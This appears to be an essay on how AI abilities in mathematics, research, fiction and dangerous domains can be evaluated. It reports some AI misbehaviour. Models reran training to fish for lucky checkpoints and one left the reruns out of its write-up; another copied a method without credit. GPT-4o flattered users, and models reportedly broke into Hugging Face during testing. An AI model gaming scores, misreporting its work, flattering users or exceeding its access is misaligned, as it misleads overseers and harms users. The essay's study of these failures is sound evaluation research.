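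Roman Sauer gives an example in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of mathematicians' first responses to OpenAI's October release. His favourite trick replaces a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave over long periods. He used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert extended that work. The trick then appeared in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that, in Sauer's words, "could not be farther apart". These later uses are evidence of the trick's importance that a referee of the first paper couldn't have had.

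The people who eventually judge a result are often people whose work it changed. If a new method succeeds, some mathematicians build careers on it and later referee papers that use it. They know the method best, but they are hardly independent judges of it. *Navigating the AI crisis* (2026) describes a related habit in which mathematicians who completed the last step of a major open problem earned the authority to say which other goals were important. This assumed that success at one goal goes with success at the others. Tao likewise argues that solving problems used to also produce new techniques, trained students and textbooks, and that heavy optimisation for solutions could break this link. By the old rule, a model with hundreds of proofs would have earned a say in what matters, although the proofs are no evidence that it can judge this well.

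Digestion may not have to be done by humans. Tao would treat a proof that no person can explain as incomplete, even if a computer has verified it. Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, also wants human understanding to stay central, and expects that mathematicians who understood the October papers would find new uses for the ideas, some of them practical. But Aaronson allows that people could leave the understanding and the applications to AI models as well. Results might then be reused within days instead of decades, and evaluators could measure their importance much sooner. But they would be measuring how much a result helps AI systems do further work, which might differ from how much it helps people understand mathematics.

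Experts can sometimes judge novelty faster than importance. Aaronson reports that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said that OpenAI's proof of it introduces a completely new construction. She could judge this soon after the release because she already knew what people had tried. It will take longer to find out how much else the construction can be used for.

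### Picking problems by taste

Thomas Bloom's lists show how much judgement goes into a set of problems before any model attempts it. Erdős sometimes stated questions unclearly, and Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each one, according to Quanta Magazine (2026). Where a problem contained several possible questions, Adamczewski and Bloom chose the one that best captured the problem's spirit, which was usually the hardest.

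Erdős often offered cash prizes, with larger sums for problems he thought harder or more important. Bloom's selection leaves out some open problems with large prizes and includes many that never had one. So even Erdős's own ranking does not settle which problems belong on the list.

Epoch AI's *Editorial Board Commentary* shows similar differences among the mathematicians who chose the problems for FrontierMath: Open Problems. Bloom writes that tastes differ widely in the field and on the board, so the most one can hope for is that each problem interests at least some mathematicians. Another member, Daniel Litt, does not care for some of the problems but defers to the specialists. Mathematicians also disagree about what mathematics is for. At the workshop behind *Shaping the Future of Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), some participants wanted formal proofs to have a greater role in research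 and teaching, while others argued for the opposite.

Litt says that interesting questions take a lot of work to come up with. In a test made of open problems, people do that work beforehand, so the model gets neither credit nor blame for the choice of questions. Litt adds that many of the solutions, especially those that break an existing record, can be judged only in retrospect, when experts can see whether the model did something new or just applied more computing to old ideas. Bloom would also ask whether the methods solve other problems and whether they change how people understand an area. He expects that answering these questions may take years or decades.

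An evaluator could instead ask models to propose questions and have experts rate the questions without knowing who wrote them. This would be a reasonable test of whether a model knows the field's current taste. But a question that later changes that taste might get poor ratings now, and training a model on these ratings would teach it to propose what experts already like.

### Counting how often papers mention a problem

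A less personal measure of a problem's importance is how much attention it gets. The blog post *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when no single year had more than four.

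An older estimate suggests how unusual this is. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* found that conjectures notable enough for Wikipedia had a half-life of about 100 years, though it warns that such lists have biases. At that rate, people would solve about 21 of 100 open problems in 34 years and about 0.35 in six months. The count of 32 is roughly 90 times the six-month figure.

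Dan Romik, the third member of Epoch's board, made the common prediction that AI breakthroughs over the following year would be fairly short and lean heavily towards counterexamples and rare objects. Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found that the share in OpenAI's October release was also about a fifth (78 of 372).

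A ranking by mentions reflects what thousands of authors paid attention to, and they wrote most of the papers without an AI test in mind. Two people who apply the same rule to the same papers should get nearly the same list. The ranking is also good evidence against the suspicion that AI solves only problems nobody cared about.

Ranking problems by how many papers mention them also has biases that more data would not remove. If 300 of the 10,000 papers in a large field mention one problem, and 60 of the 500 papers in a small field mention another, the first ranks higher, although only 3% of the papers in its field mention it, compared with 12% for the second. Problems with a name and a short statement are easier to mention and to count. Older problems have had more time to be mentioned, while a question posed last month has almost no mentions, however good it is, and a question that nobody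 has asked can't appear at all.

Mentions also measure the importance of the question, which may be greater or less than the importance of its solution. A small tweak can solve a famous conjecture, and a method invented for a minor problem can spread through several fields. If Tao is right that solving problems used to produce theories and trained people as well, 32 solutions in six months may produce less of either than 32 solutions spread over decades did.

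ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) ranks problems by AI judgement instead of mentions. Language models from several companies compared pairs of problems from a pool of 1,273 for importance. ProofAtlas says the result is not an expert consensus. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's October release included apparent proofs for 90 of the 500. The three measures broadly agree, as a quarter of Bloom's list and about a third of djbinder's top 100 were also solved within months. By any of them, AI is solving problems that mathematicians consider important. But people had posed and publicised these problems beforehand, so the solutions show little about whether a model could have chosen them itself.

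### Rediscovering a method that already exists

A rediscovery test gives a model a problem with a known solution that the model can't have read. The testers choose a solution that has already proved useful, so they don't need to judge whether it matters.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes such a test, Epoch AI's InnovationEval. The target was a recent human invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the SDPO paper, to invent a new technique for post-training, the training that improves a model after it has learned from a large body of text. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time, no internet access and a strong existing method as the baseline. The result is the share of SDPO's gain over the baseline that the model's technique achieved.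 For example, if the baseline scored 50 points and SDPO 60, a technique that scored 51.5 would have achieved 15% of the gain.

Sol achieved 35% on a generous reading. But its technique made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% when Epoch compared scores at similar running times and counted only the part of the method that was within the rules. Even this small gain seems to have come from methods Sol already had access to. Fable 5 achieved 2%, effectively no improvement. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs to get a better score by chance, which Fable 5 described as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Sol's write-up left out the reruns, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing.

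A low score could mean that a model had no good idea or that it had one and carried it out badly. Epoch also tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which came out before it had finished the write-up. Both showed signs of having memorised the SDPO paper. Astra got the highest score with a partial, uncredited copy of SDPO, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. Epoch also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original result, so poor execution must account for part of the shortfall, and 15% is not a clean measure of the ability to invent.

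The comparison is also harsh on Sol in one respect. Epoch chose the SDPO paper because its method worked, so the 15% compares Sol with a known success rather than with a typical researcher. Many human teams with the same goal and 3,000 GPU-hours would presumably have found nothing as good. The comparison also covers only one invention, so it can't rank models reliably.

Even a perfect score would not show whether a model can choose a question, because Epoch specified the kind of technique to improve and the metrics to improve it on. This is like giving Kepler two columns of numbers and asking for the formula that connects them. Each test also stops being valid once new models have been trained on the paper, which happened with this test before Epoch had reported it.

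Automatic scoring also can't establish whether a better method is new. The company Prime Intellect had agents without internet access compete to improve a training method. The scoring program could measure the improvement, but someone had to compare the winning ingredients with the literature to conclude that they all resembled existing ones and that no run had produced a fundamentally new method.

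### Asking the authors of an unpublished paper

A few projects have submitted AI-written papers to conferences to see whether reviewers would accept them, but conference review is inconsistent. In both 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge a shared set of papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Most of their agreement was on rejections, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been rerun. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the acceptances.

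Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tried what they call shadow evaluation. They gave an AI agent the central question from each of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public, so the agent couldn't look up the findings. Each paper's researchers, who had spent months on the same question, then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

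Claude Opus 4.8 worked on two questions. The first was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how well people can control them. The second was how to detect when new data no longer resemble the data that a TabPFN-type model, which makes predictions from tables, was built to handle. Claude had $3,000 of model use, additional GPU time, full internet access and five days, which the researchers extended to six.

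| Criterion | Personas paper | TabPFN paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 (reject) | 1 of 6 (strong reject) |
| Grader's confidence | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired crashed GPU machines, although nine of eleven colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck in endless errors. Their first hypotheses were also good, and resembled those the human authors had started with. But they struggled to decide which ideas deserved more work. The agent on the personas question planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried six approaches, dismissed them all within fourteen hours based on results from small or artificial data, and spent most of the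 remaining time on a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

The missing ability is hard to identify. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether the problem was a lack of creativity, a lack of judgement or a failure to abandon an early conclusion. A second run of the TabPFN question, with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software, had most of the same failures, which makes it less likely that poor agent software caused them.

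The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Two of them, David Africa and Viet Nguyen, are also among the study's authors. Some of the core team were publicly sceptical that AI would soon improve itself at a runaway pace. These would be serious problems if the verdicts had been close, but the scores were near the bottom of the scale and the graders gave specific reasons. The small number of papers and the age of the models, all of which have newer successors, are bigger limitations. The method is easy to repeat if authors are willing, but each new paper has a different question and judge, so scores from different rounds aren't directly comparable.

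Shadow evaluation comes closer to testing research judgement than rediscovery does, because the agent has to decide which hypotheses to pursue and when the evidence is good enough. But the human authors still supply the main question.

### Waiting for outside evidence

In a prospective test, a model makes a claim before the answer exists, and testers score the claim when new evidence arrives. The answer therefore can't be in the training data, and nobody has to rely on an expert's first impression.

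In *Apodex Discovery*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) include tests of this kind in a benchmark from the company Apodex. They surveyed 561 industries, collected 423 valuable problems and chose 20 for the first release. Some have known outcomes that are hidden from the model, and Apodex will score others as evidence emerges. When the outcome that matters is years away, the benchmark uses a substitute, such as a laboratory measurement instead of the benefit to patients. The company's headline results come from tasks it could score immediately. For example, its system beat the best published results by 7% in designing the protein shells of viruses that deliver gene therapy.

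Testers may have to wait years to score a model's claims. A claim made in December 2026 that takes five years to resolve can't be scored until December 2031, long after anyone needs to decide whether to use the model. Testers can choose claims that resolve in weeks, but these are less likely to be important.

Outside evidence is also selective. Suppose a model proposes 100 new uses for existing drugs, laboratories test the ten they find most plausible, and six work. The 60% success rate applies only to ideas that experts already found plausible. The 90 untested ideas may well include the most original ones. Testers could avoid this by paying for trials of a random sample, which is feasible for computer experiments but very expensive for drugs.

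The same method could test whether a model can tell which results are important. The model could read this year's mathematics papers and predict which results other authors will use over the next five years. This test would be useful and have a clear score, but a model could do well by predicting which results will be fashionable, since authors tend to use what others are already using.

### Scoring how well the evidence supports a claim

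Without waiting to see whether a result matters, evaluators can at least check whether a model's conclusions follow from its data. Wang and colleagues score the record of an investigation on six things: use of tools, repair of errors, attention to alternative explanations, coherence, evidence, and awareness of where a conclusion stops applying. The grader doesn't know which system did the work or whether the final answer was right, and doesn't see the system's private reasoning. In one of their case studies, a system named a statistical estimator that it had never run.

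This sort of check would have caught much of what went wrong in the two experiments on AI research. A reader of the logs could see that Sol and Fable 5 had repeated runs to exploit chance. In the TabPFN paper, the agent concluded from a few failed signals that no signal could work, which Nguyen called "a huge leap".

But a claim can be well supported and still uninteresting. When AI reviewers criticised the agents' drafts, the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats. These changes brought the claims closer to the evidence, which would raise a score based only on support, but Africa observed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting".

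AI reviewers might be able to judge whether a result is interesting as well as whether it is supported, but there is little evidence yet that they can. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an automated tool, recommended accepting early drafts that were probably poor, judging by the human graders' later verdicts. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), which also had reviewers examine the materials behind AI-written papers, concludes that the same tool can't be trusted on its own. The agents' own review program seemed to do better. It never accepted a draft in some fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts raised later. But both papers were bad, so a program that rejected everything would have agreed with the experts just as well. Testing whether it can recognise good research would require giving it unpublished papers that include some good ones.

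## Aesthetic quality and the disagreement of readers

Readers judge a short story by how they respond to it, and competent readers respond differently to the same text. They have much less to check than people who doubt a proof or question whether an experiment's data support its conclusion.

Making good work and judging it well are separate abilities. Many good editors write dull novels, and a language model may write stories that people enjoy but judge stories poorly. Judging matters too, because developers use models as judges in tests and in training. Evaluators need trusted judges to test a model's writing and trusted verdicts to test its judging, so they have to decide whose opinion counts before they can compute either score.

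### What an average leaves out

Suppose two readers rate three stories out of ten. The first gives them 9, 3 and 6.5, and the second gives them 3, 9 and 6.5. The third story has the highest average, although neither reader would choose it. A teacher who needs one story for both of them may be right to use the average, but it gives the wrong result if each reader can pick a story.

Some disagreement is error, since readers get tired, skim or misunderstand the rating scale. Averaging over many readers removes this error, but it also removes lasting differences of taste. The essayist Gwern, in *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity*, complains that research on "preference learning" mostly predicts what is popular on average. In one well-known case, researchers found that people disagreed up to 35% of the time even about simple summaries. They concluded that AI models could stand in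 for the human judges, rather than asking whether there was a single human preference to learn.

Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, treat the differences as something to measure. Their starting point is a separate formula for each reader:

value of a story to a reader = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …

Each x is a measurable feature of the story, such as sentence length or variety of themes, and each w is how much this reader cares about that feature. Two readers can notice the same features and still rank two stories in opposite orders.

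Marco and colleagues trained a more flexible statistical model for each of 101 readers, using five existing data sets with 1,471 stories. They then grouped the readers by which features best predicted their choices. One group consisted mainly of lay readers, who cared more about readability and rich sentence structure. The other consisted mainly of critics and writers, who cared more about themes, rhythm and shifts in feeling. The grouping is informative because the program had no data on who was an expert.

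In the same data sets, the share of comparisons in which people preferred AI writing ranges from 2% in one group of experts to 58% among business students. Expertise can't explain all of this difference, because the groups read different stories. The students compared a small model's film synopses with those of average writers, while the experts compared early chatbots' stories with stories from *The New Yorker*, which many business students might have preferred too.

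### Hume's qualified judges

The philosopher David Hume accepted that people's tastes differ but thought that some judges were better than others. In *Of the Standard of Taste*, he begins with the view that a thousand different feelings about the same object "are all right", because a feeling refers to nothing beyond itself. But he points out that nobody takes this view seriously when two works differ enough in quality. Anyone who ranked the minor poet John Ogilby as Milton's equal would seem as absurd as someone who thought a molehill was as high as Tenerife. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* describes this position as a subjectivism that does not lead to relativism.

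According to Hume, people disagree about aesthetic quality because some perceive more than others. In a story he borrows from *Don Quixote*, two men taste a cask of wine. One notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron, and everyone laughs at them. When the cask is empty, there is an old key on a leather thong at the bottom. Hume's standard of taste is the joint verdict of judges who have this delicacy, along with practice, experience comparing many works, good sense and freedom from prejudice.

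The key proves that the two men detected something real, but not that a hint of iron makes wine worse. An expert reader can likewise point to a cliché or a slip in the narrator's voice that other readers missed, and those readers can look at the line and agree that the flaw is there. Their agreement doesn't settle how much the flaw spoils the story. Hume's argument therefore supports using experts to find flaws more strongly than it supports using them to rank stories.

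A common objection to Hume's standard is that it is circular, since we identify good judges by their taste for good art and good art by the verdict of good judges. Windsor (2023), in *Not Circular*, replies that Hume has an independent way to identify good art. Hume's essay offers one candidate, lasting admiration. Homer pleased readers in Athens and Rome, and people in Paris and London still admired him two thousand years later. An evaluator could select judges by testing whether they can tell works that lasted from forgotten works of the same period. The test would suit people better than language models, which have probably been trained on the classics and much of what critics wrote about them.

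*The Chief Business of the True Judges in Hume’s Standard of Taste* (2024) argues that the joint verdict of ideal critics is a standard because it includes their blameless differences, not because they agree. On that reading, even ideal critics wouldn't supply the single ranking that a benchmark needs. A University of Warwick handout raises the more basic question of whether everyone else should defer to experts at all.

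### Experts and lay readers of the same texts

The best recent evidence on expertise comes from an experiment in which both groups judged the same kind of writing under the same conditions. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 writers from leading US creative-writing programmes to write excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same task. For 30 of the authors, they also fine-tuned ChatGPT (trained it further) on each author's complete works.

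The 28 writers and 516 college-educated lay readers then compared human and AI excerpts without knowing which was which. They made 10,920 judgements in all. The table gives the results for writing quality.

| | Experts who chose the AI text | Agreement among experts (κ) | Lay readers who chose the AI text | Agreement among lay readers (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted models | about 27% | 0.41 | about 57% | 0.08 |
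| Fine-tuned model | 58% | 0.67 | 70% | 0.12 |

The shares in the first row are calculated from the study's odds ratios, 0.13 for experts and 1.82 for lay readers. Each ratio is the odds of choosing the AI text divided by the odds of choosing the human one, so it equals the square of the ordinary odds of choosing the AI text. A ratio of 0.13 therefore means that experts chose the AI text about 27% of the time, not the 12% that ordinary odds of 0.13 would give.

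Kappa (κ) measures how much more often judges agree than they would by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If both options are equally popular, chance agreement is 50%, so a κ of 0.41 means that two judges agree about 70% of the time, and a κ of 0.08 means they agree about 54% of the time. Lay readers favoured the prompted models overall, but one lay reader's choice barely helped predict another's.

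The experts agreed with each other more than before when they judged the fine-tuned model. They mostly agreed on which pairs the AI had won and which the human had won, so the 58% result does not reflect a split between experts who liked AI writing and experts who disliked it.

Fine-tuning seems to have worked partly by removing habits that experts recognised. A program for detecting AI text flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts, 3% of the fine-tuned ones and none of the human ones. Experts tended to like detectable text less, and stylistic features, especially clichés, accounted for about 16% of that link. Lay readers did not penalise detectable text.

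*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) examined the reasons people gave for their preferences. Lay judges mentioned flow, clarity and whether the text was easy to follow, while experts wrote about narrative voice, characters' inner lives and particular choices of syntax and imagery. The study appears to share its writers and task with the earlier one, so it isn't an independent replication, but it adds interviews with 21 of the writers after they learned that they had preferred AI text. Many lost confidence in their taste, and some began to value writing more for the author's process and intention and less for the quality of the text. If those writers are right, blind comparisons of texts can't measure everything that makes writing valuable.

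These experiments have limits. The experts had also written the human excerpts, though none judged their own, and people from similar programmes may share a taste that other experts don't. The models are two generations or more out of date, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. A model that can write a good 450-word imitation may still be unable to write a good novel. The difference between the two groups of readers is the result most likely to last.

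Experts can agree more closely when the task is narrower. In *RAVEL* (2026), two trained annotators scored each piece of AI writing and agreed with a κ of 0.71. *HoWToBench* (2026) gives its annotators a shared scale, which may also help. They score paragraphs that models wrote to fill a gap in a text, using a reference paragraph that the rules define as worth four points. But a reader who dislikes the reference paragraph still has to treat it as a four, so better agreement would not show that readers had come to like the same things.

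### Ranking models by votes

An evaluator can let anyone vote instead of choosing qualified judges. On Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, users type whatever they like, get answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Nobody fixes the tasks in advance, so Arena isn't a benchmark in the strict sense, but it gives each model a score.

The number comes from the Bradley–Terry model, which assigns each AI model a rating R so that

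P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400)).

A computer finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most likely. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang describe this as a logistic regression in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. A model that wins a share p of its votes against another has a lead of 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p)) points, known as Elo points after the chess rating system. Small leads are common. In a sample leaderboard of 2025 models in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, 63 points separate first place from tenth, so the top model would win about 59% of the votes between them.

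Now imagine that 60% of readers prefer model A's stories to model B's nine times in ten, while the other 40% prefer B's nine times in ten. A's share of the votes is

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58,

which gives A a lead of about 56 points. In fact, hardly anyone has the mild preference that this lead suggests. For the majority A is ahead by 382 points, and for the minority B is ahead by 382. If the site recruits 40% of its voters from the first group and 60% from the second, A wins only 42% and B leads by 56 points. Neither model has changed.

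A population in which every reader mildly prefers A, voting for it 58% of the time, would produce the same leaderboard. It would also produce the same κ. In both populations, two randomly chosen readers agree 51% of the time, which is what chance predicts from a 58% share, so κ is zero. The low agreement among Chakrabarty and colleagues' lay readers could therefore reflect either weak preferences or strong, opposite ones.

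Repeat votes from the same reader would show whether readers are split between two strong tastes or all share the same mild preference. If a reader judges two fresh pairs of stories from A and B, the two votes match 82% of the time in the first case (0.9² + 0.1²), but only 51% of the time in the second. The regression that Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang describe uses only which models were compared and which one won, so it can't use this information.

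The example also suggests that a fair way to test a model as a judge is to have it predict the recorded choices of a named group of readers. A judge who doesn't know which group a reader belongs to can predict that reader's vote at most 58% of the time, by always saying A, while one who knows the group can be right 90% of the time. This is an ordinary benchmark task, with an answer key and a known ceiling. Deciding which group's choices should define good writing is the part that resists benchmarking.

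With three models, votes may not produce any ranking at all. Say that one writes funny stories, one sad and one strange, and that readers divide equally into three groups:

- funny first, then sad, then strange
- sad first, then strange, then funny
- strange first, then funny, then sad.

Two thirds of readers may prefer funny writing to sad, two thirds sad to strange, and two thirds strange to funny. Each reader can have a consistent order even though the majority's preferences form a cycle. The Bradley–Terry model cannot represent this cycle because it gives each kind of writing a single numerical rating. It rates all three equally and predicts an even split in each comparison, although the actual split is two to one.

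### When developers aim for votes

LMArena has told its users that their preferences "have already changed how models are trained". If so, training can carry voters' quirks into the models' writing.

Length is the clearest example. Li and colleagues at Arena added the style of the answers to their regression to separate its effect on wins from that of the model. They measured the difference in length as (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B), so a gap of 20 tokens (units of text) counts for more between short answers (0.33 for 40 against 20) than between long ones (0.02 for 520 against 500). Length had by far the most influence of any style feature. When they controlled for style, GPT-4o-mini fell below most leading models of 2024, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

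The correction is imperfect because a longer answer may also be a better one, for instance if it explains its reasoning. It is even harder to justify for fiction and poetry. One can ask how good a medical answer would be without its bold headings, but the style of a poem is much of what its readers are judging.

In April 2025, Chen, Chiang and colleagues added tone and emojis to the analysis in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Length still had more than five times the effect of any other feature, and emojis made almost no difference. The paper's table of win rates between five tones contains no cycle. This is mildly reassuring, but the table compares tones rather than models, and some of the wins by very negative answers may have come from users who asked to be insulted.

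The same month, Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that reached second place. Its answers were longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). This version fell to fifth with style control, and the standard version of Maverick ranked 32nd. The drop in rank exaggerates the difference, since the gaps between models were often small, but the two versions were still different products. In a statement that Willison reproduced, LMArena said Meta should have made clear that the version it entered was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

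If a company gets a score for a model before its public release, Arena now requires the company to confirm that it will release the identical model. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, still lets companies test several unreleased variants anonymously. With 1,000 votes against an equal opponent, chance typically moves a rating by about 11 points, so the best of ten equally good variants would look about 17 points better than it is. Arena collects new votes after release, which should correct the error due to luck. The new votes can't undo the company's choice to release whichever variant voters like most.

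Votes outside Arena can have similar effects. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signal. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. The update did well on standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions. It began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it.

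The bias can also enter through the preference models that developers train to imitate human votes. *From Lists to Emojis* reports that such models favour lists, bold text, links and emojis, and that adding less than 1% biased data can significantly bias them. In *Style Over Substance* (2025), judges rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or ungrammatical. Scoring each quality separately might help. In the same study, separate scores made AI judges much better at weighing accuracy, but did not significantly improve crowd workers' judgements.

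### AI judges of fiction

An AI judge gives repeatable scores, which can make a creative-writing test depend much less on the researcher, but those scores may not reflect what readers think. For *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) collected 100 stories by Reddit users and 100 by five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. People and an AI judge rated all of them from 1 to 5 on creativity and ten related qualities, without being told who had written them.

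| Average rating | Human stories | AI stories |
|---|---|---|
| Creativity, rated by people | 3.16 | 3.27 |
| Creativity, rated by the AI judge | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Novelty, rated by people | 3.03 | 3.18 |
| Novelty, rated by the AI judge | 4.20 | 4.90 |

People saw no significant difference in either quality. The AI judge preferred the AI stories on all eleven and gave every one of them full marks for creativity. Because these scores are identical, they can't be used to compare the five models, whatever caused them.

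It did little better at ranking the human stories. The rank correlation between its creativity ratings and people's was 0.23. If there were no ties, that would mean it ordered about 62% of pairs of stories the same way people did, compared with 50% for guessing. The correlation was 0.01 for surprise and highest, at 0.31, for elaboration, which depends partly on visible things like length and detail.

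Tutone and colleagues tested only one judge, an open model, and a stronger model might do better. Amateurs wrote the human stories, using different prompts from those used for the AI stories, so the near-tie between the two sets does not show that models write as well as professionals. But neither limitation explains why the judge ranked the human stories so differently from the way human readers did.

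Benchmark builders can drop the qualities on which people disagree. *CreativityPrism* (2025) takes a set of yes-or-no questions about stories from an earlier study and keeps only those on which expert agreement reached a κ of at least 0.4 and an AI judge passed a check against human annotators. This makes the scores more reliable, but a model gets no credit for the qualities covered only by the discarded questions, and those may include the ones readers most like to argue about.

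### Measuring variety and originality

Some measures assess how unusual or varied the writing is, rather than how good it is. The Creativity Index looks for phrases that already exist on the web. For each phrase length from 5 to 12 words, it calculates the share of a story's words that belong to no matching phrase of at least that length, then adds up the shares. A page of random words would therefore score very high. Marco and colleagues cite an earlier finding that professional authors score 66% higher than language models. Yet in Tutone and colleagues' study, the index had a correlation of only 0.07 with how creative people found a story. It may separate professionals from models as groups, but it barely predicts which story a reader will find creative.

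Tan, Choy and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks*, measure variety of meaning instead of wording. They have a model write ten possible next steps, group the steps that mean the same thing, and compute the semantic entropy

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …),

where each p is the probability of one group. If all ten steps express the same idea, H is 0. Two equally likely ideas give 0.69, and ten give 2.30. On 50 practical puzzles about using everyday objects in odd ways, the measure agreed with people's judgements of which model had the broader range of ideas (κ = 0.56), better than measures that compare wording. Larger and newer models in the Llama and Vicuna families did not score consistently higher. The check against human judgement used puzzles, though, and variety in a story may be a different matter. Nonsense can be varied too,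 which is why Tan and colleagues score success at the task separately.

Gwern wants tests that punish "mode collapse", a model's habit of returning to a few favourite outputs. Many of the proposals are games that a computer could score:

- In free association, a model keeps naming whatever word comes to mind, and the score depends on how many different words it produces and how soon it repeats one.
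- In the telephone game, it expands a summary into a story, summarises the story, expands that summary, and so on. The score is the number of rounds before two successive stories are the same.
- In "odd one out", it gets a list of examples and has to write something as different from them as possible.
- In a style-transfer test, it reduces a story to a summary and rewrites it in another genre, and a higher score means that the new version is further from the original.

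These tests are inexpensive and repeatable, and they would detect a model that gives every story the same setting. But they are easy to game. A model could win at free association by reciting a dictionary, and at the telephone game by dropping a little more of the plot with each retelling. Gwern adds a minimum standard of quality to some of the games, such as one in which a model edits the same text repeatedly until it stops or ruins the text. But another language model would decide whether the text met the standard, and Tutone and colleagues' results give little reason to trust a language model to judge fiction.

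Models can also each score high for variety while writing stories similar to one another's. Suppose two models each divide their stories evenly between lighthouse keepers and clockmakers. Each model's stories have an entropy of 0.69, and so does the combined set, so a reader gains no variety by using both. If the second model wrote about beekeepers and smugglers instead, its score would still be 0.69, but the combined set would score 1.39. Comparing the combined score with the separate ones would therefore measure how much variety each model adds to the others.

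The experiment with imitated authors gives indirect evidence that models share some habits of style. One detector recognised 97% of the prompted excerpts, although they came from three companies' models and imitated 50 different authors. A detector of this sort can't show whether the models also kept inventing the same characters and plots.

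## Dangerous capabilities that cannot be tested directly or openly

People mostly agree on what success would look like for a dangerous ability, such as a break-in at a hospital's computer network or a working biological weapon, but nobody is allowed to attempt these things to find out whether a model can do them. Evaluators use safer substitutes and then have to argue for what the results imply about the dangerous ability.

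Even a contained test can go wrong. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during safety testing.

A realistic test may also be dangerous to publish. Chris Canal, who runs the model-evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that the company had been asked for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, one in which models must find and exploit serious software flaws that nobody has published. To build it, EquiStamp would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Publishing the test would then give the flaws to attackers, and reporting the flaws so that others could fix them would soon leave the test without usable questions.

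People worried about misuse also want to know the most a model could do, which is hard to test because a determined attacker may work harder than the testers did to draw out an ability, or train the model further. A model that fails a test may therefore still have the ability, although a pass shows that it does. According to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, the security company Armadin says its AI agents surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, with the help of extra training and human expertise. Testers who skipped that work would presumably have recorded lower scores.

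A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test.

### Questions about dangerous knowledge

The least realistic substitute for direct testing is a set of questions. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, consists of questions about solving problems that come up in laboratory work with viruses. In early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to a researcher's essay for the evaluation group METR (2026).

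Such tests were most useful when models did badly on them. A model that knows much less than an expert probably can't guide a beginner through work that needs an expert, so companies could cite low scores as evidence of low risk. High scores are much weaker evidence of high risk, because someone still has to do the work. Now that models beat experts on most of these tests, the scores can't establish whether the risk is low or high.

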